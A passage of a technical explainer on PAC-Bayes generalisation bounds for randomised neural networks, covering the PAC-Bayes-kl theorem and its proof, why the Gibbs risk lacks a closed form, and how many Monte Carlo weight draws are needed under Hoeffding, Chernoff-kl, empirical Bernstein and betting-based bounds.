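# Estimating the risk of randomised neural networks by sampling, and how tight PAC-Bayes bounds are

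## What is a randomised predictor, and what does a PAC-Bayes bound say about it?

A randomised predictor has a probability distribution over settings of its parameters and draws a new setting from it for every prediction. PAC-Bayes bounds are theorems in statistical learning theory that put an upper limit on how often such a predictor will err on data not used in its training. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's term for guarantees that hold with high probability over the choice of training examples. "Bayes" refers to the Bayesian names, prior and posterior, for the two distributions that the theorems compare. The first theorems date from the late 1990s, and researchers have applied them to neural networks since 2001 because the guarantee can be computed from the training data, without a separate test set. One term in the bound is an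 average over every network that the distribution can produce. For neural networks, researchers usually estimate this average by drawing networks at random and allowing for the sampling error.

### Risk, training error and overfitting

A neural network's weights are the numbers, often millions of them, that determine how it turns an input into a label. Write w for the whole list. The risk L(w) is the probability that the network with weights w mislabels a new example from the source that also supplied the training data. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows the distribution behind the source. The training error L̂(w) is the share of the n training examples that the network mislabels, and anyone can compute that. (The theory works for any loss between 0 and 1; the error rate is the case in which each example costs either 0 or 1.)

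If someone fixes w before looking at the data, the training error is a good guide to the risk. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded random quantities, gives

L(w) ≤ L̂(w) + √( log(1/δ) / (2n) )

with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the examples. (Logarithms are natural throughout.) With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 the added term is about 0.012. Training destroys the premise, however. It searches a huge set of networks for one with a low training error, and some of the networks it likes best merely had luck with these particular examples. Their risk is then well above their training error, which is what overfitting means.

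The classical fix is to require the inequality to hold for all the candidate networks at once. If the search covers M networks listed before the data arrive, the chance that the inequality fails for at least one of them is at most the sum of the M individual chances. This is the union bound, and it changes log(1/δ) to log(M/δ). Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, works through a case with 100 classifiers and 1,000 examples, where the best classifier errs on 26% of the examples. The bound puts its risk below 32.2% with 95% confidence.

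Alquier then applies the same formula to a small neural network. Its inputs are greyscale images of 100 × 100 pixels, it has 100 hidden units, and each of its 1,000,100 weights is either −1 or +1, so there are 2^1,000,100 possible networks. Suppose that one of them labels all of 10,000 training images correctly. The bound on its error rate is then 5.89, or 589%. (Alquier prints 13.58, but the formula gives 5.89.) Such a bound is called vacuous because it is no better than what was known without any learning, for instance that an error rate cannot exceed 100%. With a million images the bound falls to 0.589, which is still worse than the 50% error rate of guessing between the two labels at random. Reducing it to 10% would take about 35 million images.

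If each weight can take only a fixed number of values, log M is proportional to the number of weights. Real networks have continuous weights, so M is infinite, and classical theory replaces log M with the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the networks in the class can label in every possible way. For neural networks, the VC dimension also grows with the number of weights. Both kinds of bound therefore become vacuous when the weights far outnumber the examples, as they usually do in modern networks.

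### Drawing the weights at random

*Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1999) offered an alternative to the VC dimension for classes with continuous parameters. Unlike the union bound, which applies to single networks, its theorems apply to a probability distribution Q over weights.

Given Q, the Gibbs predictor works as follows. An input x arrives; the predictor draws a weight vector w from Q, runs the network with those weights on x and outputs the label. For the next input it draws again. Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, who call it the Gibbs classifier, point out that it can give two different answers to the same input. Its error rate on new data is the Gibbs risk,

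L(Q) = the average of L(w) over w drawn from Q,

and the matching quantity on the training set is the empirical Gibbs risk,

L̂(Q) = the average of L̂(w) over w drawn from Q.

If Q gives probability 1/2 to each of two networks, with risks of 2% and 6%, the Gibbs risk is 4%.

*Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020) considers two other ways to predict with Q. One always uses the mean of the distribution, and the other is an ensemble that combines the predictions of all the weight settings. A bound on L(Q) applies to the predictor that draws new weights for each prediction, and it does not apply to the other two without further argument.

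### Prior, posterior and KL divergence

The theorems need a second distribution over weights, the prior P, which must be fixed without the data that enter the bound. Q is called the posterior, and it may depend on those data in any way. These terms have a different meaning in Bayesian statistics, where the prior and the likelihood of the data together determine the posterior. In PAC-Bayes, as Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues stress, the prior is only a reference distribution, no likelihood connects it to Q, and there is no "true" posterior for Q to approximate. The bound is still valid if the prior is badly chosen, but it will be large.

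A Gibbs predictor can use any Q, not just the Gibbs posterior, which is proportional to the prior times an exponential that decreases as the training loss increases. Most work on neural networks uses a Gaussian Q.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far Q has moved from P:

KL(Q‖P) = the average of log( Q(w)/P(w) ) over w drawn from Q.

It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The usual choice for a network is to give every weight its own independent normal distribution, a "diagonal Gaussian". Let weight j have mean μⱼ and standard deviation sⱼ under Q, and mean νⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ under P. Then the divergence is a sum over weights:

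KL(Q‖P) = Σⱼ [ (μⱼ − νⱼ)² / (2σⱼ²) + ½ ( sⱼ²/σⱼ² − 1 + log(σⱼ²/sⱼ²) ) ]

The first part measures how far a weight's mean has moved from the prior's, and the second measures how much its spread has changed. Moving the mean by one prior standard deviation adds 0.5 to the divergence, and narrowing the spread to a tenth of the prior's adds about 1.8. A weight that keeps its prior distribution adds nothing, so the divergence need not grow with the number of weights.

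The KL term also explains why the predictor has to be random. If the class is finite or countable and Q puts all its probability on a single network w, then KL(Q‖P) = log(1/P(w)). When P is uniform over M networks, this is log M, the term in the union bound. McAllester (2003) notes in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* that a Q spread over exponentially many networks with similar training errors can give a tighter bound. With continuous weights, Q has to be spread out. A continuous prior gives each exact weight vector probability zero, so a Q concentrated on one vector has infinite divergence and the bound is useless.

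### The PAC-Bayes-kl bound

McAllester's original theorem covered only posteriors made by restricting the prior to a subset of the class and rescaling it. His 2003 paper extends it to arbitrary ones. With probability at least 1−δ over the n training examples, for all Q at once,

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ) + log n + 2) / (2n − 1) ).

This has the shape of the union bound, with the KL divergence where log M used to be.

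In 2001 John Langford and Matthias Seeger found a tighter version, now known as the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. It measures the gap between training error and risk with the binary kl,

kl(q‖p) = q log(q/p) + (1−q) log((1−q)/(1−p)),

which is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p. The sharpened constant is from 2004 and is the work of Maurer, in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*. In that form the theorem reads: if the examples are independent draws from one distribution, the loss lies between 0 and 1, and P does not depend on the examples, then with probability at least 1−δ, for all Q at once,

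kl( L̂(Q) ‖ L(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ) ) / n.

The KL term usually makes up most of the right-hand side, which we call c. For n = 60,000, log(2√n) is about 6.2, which adds only 0.0001 to c. An earlier form of the bound had log(2n) instead and divided by n−1. Maurer calls the improvement over that form unspectacular but significant in terms of confidence. For n = 10,000, a bound that used to hold with a failure probability of 1 in 100 now holds with a failure probability of less than 1 in 10,000.

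### Why it holds for every Q at once

The proof, which Germain and colleagues set out in full, is short. It turns on one quantity that involves the data and the prior but not the posterior:

Z = the average of exp( n · kl(L̂(w)‖L(w)) ) over w drawn from P.

Z is large when the training sample gives a badly wrong picture of many of the networks that the prior would draw.

The first step is the change-of-measure inequality. For any function φ of the weights and any Q, the average of φ under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(φ) under P. It follows from the definition of the divergence and the concavity of the logarithm. Put φ(w) = n · kl(L̂(w)‖L(w)), and the last term is log Z. Because the binary kl is convex, its value at the two averages L̂(Q) and L(Q) is no larger than its average under Q. Together these give

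n · kl( L̂(Q) ‖ L(Q) ) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log Z.

No probability has entered yet. The inequality holds for every sample and every Q.

The second step bounds Z with Markov's inequality. Z is never negative, so it exceeds E[Z]/δ, its mean divided by δ, with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1−δ, log Z is at most log(E[Z]/δ).

What remains is to show that the mean of Z, over all the samples that could have arisen, is at most 2√n. This is where the prior's independence of the data comes in. It allows one to swap the order of averaging, first over samples with w held fixed and then over w. For a fixed w, the number of training errors follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability L(w). On writing out the mean of exp(n · kl), the unknown L(w) cancels, and what is left depends on n alone:

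Σₖ (n choose k) · (k/n)ᵏ · (1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with k running from 0 to n.

Maurer proved that this sum is at most 2√n for n ≥ 8, and Germain and colleagues checked the smaller cases by computation. Losses strictly between 0 and 1 can only lower the mean, again by convexity. Dividing by n gives the theorem.

Maurer also showed that the sum is at least √n for n ≥ 2, so a proof along these lines cannot remove the √n. He names Markov's inequality as the loosest step.

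With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, Z is not too large, and the inequality then holds for every posterior Q at once, because Z does not depend on Q. One can therefore train on the data, try a hundred posteriors, keep the one with the smallest bound and quote that bound at the original confidence, even if the search stopped before finding the best posterior. An ordinary confidence interval holds for one predictor fixed in advance, so using it to choose among a hundred requires a union bound. The prior P cannot be chosen as freely. If it is adjusted to the same examples, the swap of averages is no longer valid and the theorem does not apply.

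### From the bound to a number

The theorem limits a kl, and what a user wants is a limit on L(Q). For a fixed q, kl(q‖p) is zero at p = q and increases steadily as p rises above q. So there is a largest p that satisfies the inequality, and the notation for it is

kl⁻¹(q|c) = the largest p with kl(q‖p) ≤ c.

The bound becomes L(Q) ≤ kl⁻¹( L̂(Q) | c ). García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) note in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* that this inverse has no known formula but is easy to compute numerically, for example by repeatedly halving an interval.

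Those who want a formula can use Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p−q)², which leads to

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √(c/2).

This is McAllester's bound again with slightly better constants. It is simple, and for a network that fits its training data well it gives away a great deal. Take n = 60,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a posterior with KL(Q‖P) = 591. Then c = (591 + 9.2)/60,000, or 0.010, and the two versions compare like this:

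| Empirical Gibbs risk L̂(Q) | Bound by kl⁻¹ | Bound by L̂(Q) + √(c/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 7.1% |
| 1% | 3.1% | 8.1% |
| 30% | 36.7% | 37.1% |

The difference hardly matters at a training error of 30%, but at zero the simple formula gives a bound seven times too large. This is because the average of many tosses of a heavily biased coin fluctuates much less than the average of as many fair tosses, and Pinsker's inequality in effect assumes a fair coin. At zero training error the inverse is exactly 1 − exp(−c), which is roughly c for small c. So if the divergence stays the same while the data increase fourfold, the exact bound shrinks to about a quarter and the simple one only to about half. Networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so the difference matters most near zero training error. Several closed formulas stay closer to the exact inverse there. They serve mainly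 as training objectives, since one can always invert the kl itself to get the final number.

A PAC-Bayes bound can still be vacuous. It is useful only if the KL divergence is small compared with n, which may not be true for a large network. If training narrows each of a million weights to a tenth of its prior spread, the KL divergence is about 1.8 million. With 60,000 examples, c is then about 30 and the bound is 100% to many decimal places.

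Alquier's network, with its 1,000,100 weights of −1 or +1, shows how leaving weights random can lower the bound. If the prior sets each weight by a fair coin toss and there are a million training images, a posterior that fixes every weight has a divergence of about 693,000. The exact bound is then 50.0% even with a training error of zero, which is no better than guessing. But if only 10,000 of the weights matter for the task, and the network still makes no training errors when the other 990,100 are drawn at random for every prediction, the divergence drops to 10,000 × log 2, about 6,900. The bound is then 0.7%, although the network is the same size. Whether real networks tolerate anything like that much randomness in their weights is an empirical question, and the size of the bound depends on the answer.

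## Why does the expected risk of a randomised neural network have no closed form?

The PAC-Bayes-kl bound depends on the empirical Gibbs risk L̂(Q), which nobody knows how to compute exactly for a neural network, even though the training data and the distribution Q are both fully known. Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet (2021), in *Wide stochastic networks*, call L̂(Q) the "most troublesome term" in the bound.

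### Two averages

The Gibbs risk L(Q) averages over unseen examples and over weights. The bound takes care of the average over examples, which no amount of computing power could supply. The average over weights remains:

L̂(Q) = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that a network drawn from Q mislabels training example i.

Whoever trained the predictor chose Q, so pᵢ depends on nothing unknown. But computing pᵢ means integrating Q over all the weight vectors that misclassify example i, and this integral has as many dimensions as the network has weights.

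The expected risk is an average over all the network's weights, and the error does not split into one term per weight because the effect of one weight depends on the values of the others. The KL divergence between two diagonal Gaussians is also an average over all the weights, but it does split into one term per weight, and each term can be averaged separately, so high dimension alone does not rule out a formula.

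### Linear classifiers have a formula

A linear classifier predicts the sign of w·x, the weighted sum of the inputs, and the label y is −1 or +1. Let Q be the Gaussian N(μ, σ²I) over the weights, where each weight has its own mean and all share the standard deviation σ.

For a fixed input x, the score w·x is a sum of independent normal variables, so it is normal too, with mean μ·x and standard deviation σ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. The classifier errs when y times the score is negative. The probability of that is

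p = Φ( −y μ·x / (σ‖x‖) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If y μ·x = 2 and ‖x‖ = 1, the error probability is 2.3% for σ = 1 and 15.9% for σ = 2. Averaging p over the training examples gives L̂(Q) exactly, whether there are two weights or two million. If the weights have different standard deviations sⱼ, the formula still holds with √(Σⱼ sⱼ²xⱼ²) in place of σ‖x‖.

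In *PAC-Bayes & Margins* (2002), Langford and Shawe-Taylor had already reduced the error of a randomised linear classifier to a one-dimensional Gaussian tail probability, using a posterior that was Gaussian in every direction except one.

The formula also helps with training. The error rate of a single network is a step function of its weights. A tiny change in the weights usually alters no prediction, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't use it. An average over a few sampled networks has the same problem, but the exact average p changes smoothly with μ. Without such a formula, most methods train on a smooth substitute for the error rate, so they don't minimise the quantity in the bound.

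### Two hidden units are enough to lose it

Take a network with one number x as input, two hidden units and four weights:

f(x) = v₁·relu(u₁x) + v₂·relu(u₂x),

where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network predicts the sign of f(x), with zero counted as −1. All four weights are independent and Gaussian.

Suppose that u₁ and u₂ have already been drawn. The hidden outputs h₁ = relu(u₁x) and h₂ = relu(u₂x) are then fixed numbers, and f(x) = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ is a linear classifier with input (h₁, h₂). If v₁ and v₂ have means b₁ and b₂ and standard deviation σ, the error probability is

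Φ( −y (b₁h₁ + b₂h₂) / (σ√(h₁² + h₂²)) ).

This still has to be averaged over u₁ and u₂. The argument for the linear classifier does not work here, because it relied on a sum of independent normal variables being normal. The hidden outputs are not normal, since each is exactly zero with positive probability, and they enter the formula through a ratio.

For a numerical case, give all four weights mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and let x = 1 and y = +1. The calculation splits according to how many hidden units have a positive output:

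| Hidden units switched on | Probability | Error rate in that case | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 100% | 2.52% |
| One | 26.7% | 15.9% | 4.24% |
| Both | 70.8% | 9.8% on average | 6.95% |

The total is 13.7%, although the network with every weight at its mean labels this input correctly. The first two rows follow from Φ alone. In the third, the error rate varies between 7.9% and 15.9% with the ratio of u₁ to u₂, and its average comes from numerical integration. This is easy with two variables because a grid with 100 values for each has 10,000 points.

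### Why a grid fails and random draws do not

Suppose the input is an image of 784 pixels and the hidden layer has 600 units, so the first layer has 470,400 weights. For a fixed image, each hidden unit receives one weighted sum of the pixels, which is a single Gaussian number. Once Φ accounts for the output weights, the average runs over only these 600 independent numbers. But even a grid with two values for each of them has 2⁶⁰⁰ points, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰.

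A second hidden layer makes the integral harder to compute. The inputs to the second layer are again independent and Gaussian if the first layer's outputs are fixed, but they are neither independent nor Gaussian after averaging over those outputs, because all the units in the second layer receive the same random outputs. The integral becomes nested, and with 600 units in each layer it has 1,200 variables.

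Random sampling avoids the grid by drawing m weight vectors independently from Q and averaging their training errors. Each training error lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 1/4, and the standard deviation of the mean is at most 1/(2√m). This bound does not depend on the number of weights, so halving it takes four times as many draws in any dimension. On a regular grid, the error for a smooth function typically shrinks with the square of the spacing, so halving the error in 600 dimensions takes 2³⁰⁰ times as many points. The sampling estimate is random and can be too low, so a certificate has to add an allowance for that.

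Sampling is not always the most efficient way to estimate an average over a network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that passes an approximate description of the distribution of each layer's values through the network, without sampling. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes beat sampling by a factor of over 100 with the same amount of computation. However, it averages over random inputs to a network with fixed weights, whereas the risk of a Gibbs predictor is an average over random weights. Its guarantee also cannot serve as a risk certificate, because it bounds the mean squared error across many randomly initialised networks, and a certificate must give an upper bound that holds for one particular posterior.

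### Designs that make part of the average exact

Several groups have chosen networks for which the Φ formula does more of the work.

Letarte, Germain and colleagues, in *Dichotomize and Generalize* (2019), replace relu by the sign function, so that every hidden unit outputs −1 or +1. With Gaussian weights of standard deviation 1, a first-layer unit with mean weights μ outputs +1 with probability Φ(μ·x/‖x‖), independently of the other units. A layer of d units can produce 2ᵈ patterns of signs, and the probability of each pattern is a product of d such factors. Given the pattern, the output weights form a linear classifier once more. The error probability is therefore an exact finite sum,

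p = Σ over patterns s of P(s) · Φ( −y b·s/√d ),

where b holds the means of the output weights. With three hidden units the sum has eight terms and with ten it has 1,024, but with 600 it is as hopeless as the grid. For wide layers Letarte and colleagues therefore draw patterns at random from P(s).

In deeper networks, the number of patterns in one layer is multiplied by the number in the next. To avoid this, Letarte and colleagues turn the network into a tree in which no two units share an input. The units in each layer then stay independent, and each layer needs only its own sum. The tree has far more weights than the network, and its KL divergence grows accordingly. *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Aggregated Binary Activated Neural Networks with Probabilities over Representations* (2021) uses exact computation, which limits it to narrow layers.

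*Differentiable PAC–Bayes Objectives with Partially Aggregated Neural Networks* (Biggs and Guedj, 2021) samples the hidden layers, which can be of any kind, and averages over the last layer exactly. In the two-unit example, this means drawing u₁ and u₂ at random and using Φ to account for v₁ and v₂. The paper proves that the resulting estimate never has a higher variance than one that samples every layer, because the exact average removes the randomness that sampling the last layer would add. With the numbers above, the variance of a single draw falls from 0.118 to 0.020, so about a sixth as many draws give the same precision. The gain shrinks as the means of the last layer's weights grow, because the randomness in those weights then seldom changes the prediction.

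The lower variance made a large difference in training. The 2020 preprint of Biggs and Guedj's paper reports training networks with three hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, with the digits merged into two classes. When the gradient estimates sampled the last layer as well, training went so badly that the bound on the error rate was 100%. With the last layer averaged exactly, the same objective gave bounds of 21.7% for sign units and 15.5% for relu units.

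Clerico and colleagues began with wide networks. The output of a network with one hidden layer is a sum of independent contributions from its many hidden units, so by the central limit theorem it is close to Gaussian when the layer is wide. Its mean and variance have formulas for ReLU units, and with two classes Φ then gives the error probability without sampling. Clerico and colleagues also prove a limit on the error of this approximation, which shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the width. On two-class MNIST with 1,200 hidden units, the bound was 17.4% with the Gaussian formula and 17.7% with 150,000 random draws of the weights. Nearly all of that difference is the allowance for sampling error.

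A certificate that uses an approximation must also include a limit on the approximation's error. Clerico and colleagues found that, with about a thousand hidden units, adding this limit gave a looser bound than sampling with about 100,000 draws. They therefore use the Gaussian formula only for training and compute the final certificate by sampling.

The argument covers only a single hidden layer, because the units in later layers are not independent. Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet (2022), in *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes*, remove this restriction by combining their method with that of Biggs and Guedj. Given the values in the last hidden layer, the output of a network with Gaussian output weights is exactly Gaussian, whatever the width or depth, so only the hidden layers need sampling during training. With more than two classes, the probability that the correct class has the highest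 of, say, ten independent Gaussian scores is still a one-dimensional integral without a simple formula, which they also estimate by sampling. For the final bound they draw all the weights 150,000 times. This took so long that they used only 10,000 draws when comparing training settings.

### Is the integral provably hard?

The nearest published hardness result concerns random inputs. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved that computing the exact average output of a logistic regression, a weighted sum passed through an S-shaped curve, is #P-hard when the inputs are independent fair coin tosses. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check, and a fast algorithm for one would imply that P = NP. The result extends to neural networks whose units use the same curve.

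Their proof starts from number partitioning: given a list of d whole numbers, count the ways to split it into two groups with equal totals. This problem can be encoded in a randomised network with sign units and Gaussian weights. The network has d hidden units with mean weights of zero, each of which outputs −1 or +1 with probability 1/2, and one extra unit whose mean weights are so large that it practically always outputs +1. The means of the output weights are the d numbers, and 1 for the extra unit, all multiplied by the same large constant. If the numbers have an even total, the network's score is positive when their signed sum is zero or more and negative otherwise, except with a tiny probability. For an example labelled +1, the error probability p is the share of sign patterns with a negative sum. Positive sums are equally common by symmetry, so the share with a sum of exactly zero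 is 1 − 2p, and multiplying this by 2ᵈ gives the number of equal splits. Any fast method of computing p to slightly more than d binary digits would therefore solve the counting problem.

No published theorem appears to settle whether a closed form exists for relu units with Gaussian weights, so for those networks "no closed form" means that nobody has found one. The hardness argument doesn't rule out a good approximation, because it depends on knowing p to a number of digits that grows with the network. A risk certificate needs only two or three decimal places, which random draws can supply at any network size.

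## How many random draws of the weights are needed?

Let W₁, …, W_m be m weight vectors drawn independently from Q after training has ended. Each is an ordinary network with fixed weights, and running it on the n training examples gives its training error L̂(Wⱼ) exactly. The estimate of the empirical Gibbs risk is the average

A = (1/m) Σⱼ L̂(Wⱼ).

The sampling allowance is the amount added to A to make the sum at least L̂(Q) with probability at least 1−δ′. The number of draws needed depends on how small the allowance should be, on δ′, and on how much the training error varies between draws. The number of training examples, like the number of weights, matters little.

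### Hoeffding's bound

Hoeffding's inequality, which bounded the risk of a single fixed network earlier, applies here with the roles changed. The training set is now fixed and the networks are the random sample:

P( L̂(Q) ≥ A + ε ) ≤ exp(−2mε²).

To prove this bound, write Dⱼ = L̂(Q) − L̂(Wⱼ) for how far draw j falls below the mean. For any λ > 0, the average of the Dⱼ is at least ε exactly when exp(λ Σⱼ Dⱼ) is at least exp(λmε). By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the mean of exp(λ Σⱼ Dⱼ) divided by exp(λmε). Because the draws are independent, that mean is a product of m equal factors. By Hoeffding's lemma, each factor is at most exp(λ²/8), because Dⱼ has mean zero and a range of length 1. The probability is therefore at most exp(mλ²/8 − λmε), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2mε²).

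Setting the right-hand side equal to δ′ gives the allowance for a given number of draws, and the number of draws for a given allowance:

ε = √( log(1/δ′) / (2m) ), m = log(1/δ′) / (2ε²).

With δ′ = 0.01, an allowance of 0.01 (one percentage point) takes about 23,000 draws, and an allowance of 0.001 takes about 2.3 million. Each further decimal place of precision takes a hundred times as many draws, but raising the confidence by lowering δ′ from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles the number.

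### The Chernoff bound in kl form

Like Pinsker's inequality, Hoeffding's bound in effect assumes a fair coin, which is too pessimistic when the average is close to zero. The Chernoff bound in kl form avoids this. With probability at least 1−δ′,

L̂(Q) ≤ kl⁻¹( A | log(2/δ′)/m ).

For coin tosses this is a classical result. Training errors are fractions such as 1,485/55,000, so the bound needs one more step to cover them. The function exp(−λx) is convex, so between x = 0 and x = 1 its graph lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints:

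exp(−λx) ≤ 1 − x + x·exp(−λ).

If we set x = L̂(Wⱼ) and average over the draws, the right-hand side becomes 1 − L̂(Q) + L̂(Q)·exp(−λ), which is the mean of exp(−λx) when x is the toss of a coin with bias L̂(Q). The rest of the proof uses only this mean, so the bound for coin tosses also holds for the training errors. With the best λ, the probability that A is at most q, for any q below L̂(Q), is at most exp(−m·kl(q‖L̂(Q))).

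Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, state the bound for coin tosses and apply it to training errors. Foong, Bruinsma and Burt (2022), in *A Note on the Chernoff Bound for Random Variables*, write out the proof for variables with values between 0 and 1, because this extension was less well known. They also show that log(1/δ′) can replace log(2/δ′). The 2 is needed only for an interval with both a lower and an upper limit, and a certificate needs only the upper limit.

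Dziugaite and Roy drew 150,000 networks with δ′ = 0.01, and the training errors of their Gibbs predictors were close to 0.027. For these values the kl form gives an allowance of about 0.0014, while Hoeffding's bound with the same log(2/δ′) gives 0.0042 and would take about 1.4 million draws to match the kl form. Replacing log(2/δ′) with log(1/δ′) lowers the kl allowance only to 0.0013. If none of the 150,000 networks makes a mistake, the kl allowance is only 0.00004.

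Using 150,000 draws has since become a convention. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues adopted it together with δ′ = 0.01, and García-Pérez and colleagues still used it in 2025. Running time varies widely. The thesis *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) reports about 110 hours for a full run with a small convolutional network, most of it spent on the draws, and about 25 minutes for a run without them. García-Pérez and colleagues report a few minutes per run on an RTX 4090 graphics card.

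### One random example per draw, or the whole training set

The allowance from the kl form depends only on the average error and the number of draws, not on how many examples each drawn network is tested on. Langford and Caruana, in *(Not) Bounding the True Error* (2001), tested each network on a single random training example. Each test then gives an error with probability L̂(Q), and m draws take m evaluations. Dziugaite and Roy tested each of their 150,000 networks on all 55,000 training images, for a total of 8.25 billion evaluations. Under the kl form, testing each network on one random image would have given the same allowance with 150,000 evaluations.

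What the additional work does change is the variance. Write p for L̂(Q) and V for the variance of the training error from one drawn network to another. The outcome of a test on one random example has variance

p(1−p) = V + (the average of L̂(W)(1−L̂(W)) over W drawn from Q).

The second part comes from the choice of the example, and testing on the whole training set removes it. Suppose that the training errors of the drawn networks have a standard deviation of 0.005, a value assumed for illustration, around a mean of 0.027. A test on a single random example then has a standard deviation of 0.162, compared with 0.005 for a test on the whole set. After 150,000 draws, the standard error of the average is 0.0004 in the first case and 0.00001 in the second. Dziugaite and Roy's estimate was therefore probably far more accurate than the allowance of 0.0014 suggests, but neither Hoeffding's bound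 nor the kl form reflects this.

All 55,000 tests of one network share the same weights, so an unlucky draw affects all of them, and the 8.25 billion evaluations are not 8.25 billion independent tests. *Certifying Whether to Adapt* (Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about its own certificates, where a network reused on every example counts as one independent replicate.

Langford and Caruana's scheme is more efficient per evaluation, and for a fully connected network with independent Gaussian weights it does not require drawing the weights. One can instead draw, layer by layer, the single Gaussian number that reaches each hidden unit. For the first layer of the 600-unit network, this takes 600 random numbers instead of 470,400. The examples need not be random either. If every training image gets its own fresh draw, the outcomes are independent coin tosses with different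 biases whose average is L̂(Q), and both bounds still hold. Three passes through 55,000 images would give m = 165,000 and an allowance of 0.0013, whereas Dziugaite and Roy made 150,000 passes. With fewer passes the average is noisier, so the final number changes slightly from one run to the next. Convolutional layers are less convenient because they apply the same random weights at many places in the image.

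Single tests also allow an exact calculation. The number of errors in m independent tests with the same bias follows a binomial distribution, so one can search numerically for the largest bias at which the probability of seeing no more errors than were observed is at least δ′. With 4,050 errors in 150,000 tests, the allowance is about 0.0010, compared with 0.0013 from the one-sided kl form. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) uses a binomial bound of this kind, but for the errors of an ordinary network on held-out test data.

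### Using the variance

The kl form does not benefit from low variance because of the step that replaces each training error with a coin toss. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a coin toss has the largest variance of any quantity between 0 and 1 with the same mean. Its extreme example is a quantity that always equals 1/2. The average is then exact after one draw, but the width of the kl interval still shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m.

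An empirical Bernstein bound measures the variance from the same draws and uses it in the allowance. The version in Maurer and Pontil (2009), *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, reads as follows in the present notation. With probability at least 1−δ′,

L̂(Q) ≤ A + √( 2 V̂ log(2/δ′) / m ) + 7 log(2/δ′) / (3(m−1)),

where V̂ is the sample variance of the m training errors. Nobody has to know the true variance. The proof starts from Bennett's inequality, which has the same shape but contains the true variance, and combines it with a second inequality that limits how far the sample variance can fall below the true one. The two inequalities share the failure probability, which is why the formula has log(2/δ′).

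With a standard deviation of 0.005, δ′ = 0.01 and 10,000 draws, the first term is 0.0002 and the second is 0.0012. The kl form needs 150,000 draws to get down to their total of 0.0014. The next table compares the allowances at an average of 0.027, with log(2/δ′) in all three bounds.

| Draws m | Hoeffding | kl form | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.163 | 0.088 | 0.127 |
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
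| 10,000 | 0.016 | 0.0056 | 0.0014 |
| 150,000 | 0.0042 | 0.0014 | 0.00012 |

Below a few hundred draws, the kl form is better because the last term of the empirical Bernstein bound is very large. With many draws, empirical Bernstein is at worst slightly looser. Even if the variance had its largest possible value, p(1−p), 150,000 draws would give 0.00144 with empirical Bernstein and 0.00138 with the kl form. Because each bound can fail, computing both and keeping the smaller requires running each at δ′/2.

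Some term like the last one is unavoidable. Suppose that one network in 10,000 under Q mislabels every example and the others make no mistakes. L̂(Q) is then 0.0001, but 10,000 draws have a 37% chance of missing the bad network, in which case the sample variance is zero. More generally, if a share r of the networks mislabels every example, m draws miss them all with probability (1−r)ᵐ. A method that assumes only that the loss is between 0 and 1 therefore cannot certify a value of L̂(Q) below 1 − δ′^(1/m), which is about log(1/δ′)/m for large m, even when every drawn network is perfect. For δ′ = 0.01, an allowance of 0.001 requires at least 4,600 draws.

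At δ′ = 0.01, the limit is 37% with ten draws and 0.5% with 1,000. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (Kim, Gouk and colleagues, 2025) computes certificates from only ten draws with a finite-sample correction, and checks the result with 1,000. Its distribution Q covers only the few coefficients used to blend several trained networks into one, so the drawn networks may plausibly behave almost alike. But a correction much smaller than 37 percentage points requires some such assumption, because ten draws cannot establish that the networks behave alike.

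### Betting-based intervals

A newer family of intervals also adapts to the variance and comes closer to the limit. To test whether L̂(Q) equals μ, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each draw that the training error will come out below μ. With a fixed negative stake λ, the gambler's money after m draws is the product of the factors 1 + λ(L̂(Wⱼ) − μ). If L̂(Q) = μ, the game is fair, and by Ville's inequality (a version of Markov's that covers all times at once) the probability that the money ever reaches 1/δ′ is at most δ′. The interval therefore excludes every μ for which the money reaches 1/δ′, and its upper limit is the largest μ that remains. If the training errors vary little, the gambler can bet heavily at little risk, so even a μ slightly above L̂(Q) is soon rejected.

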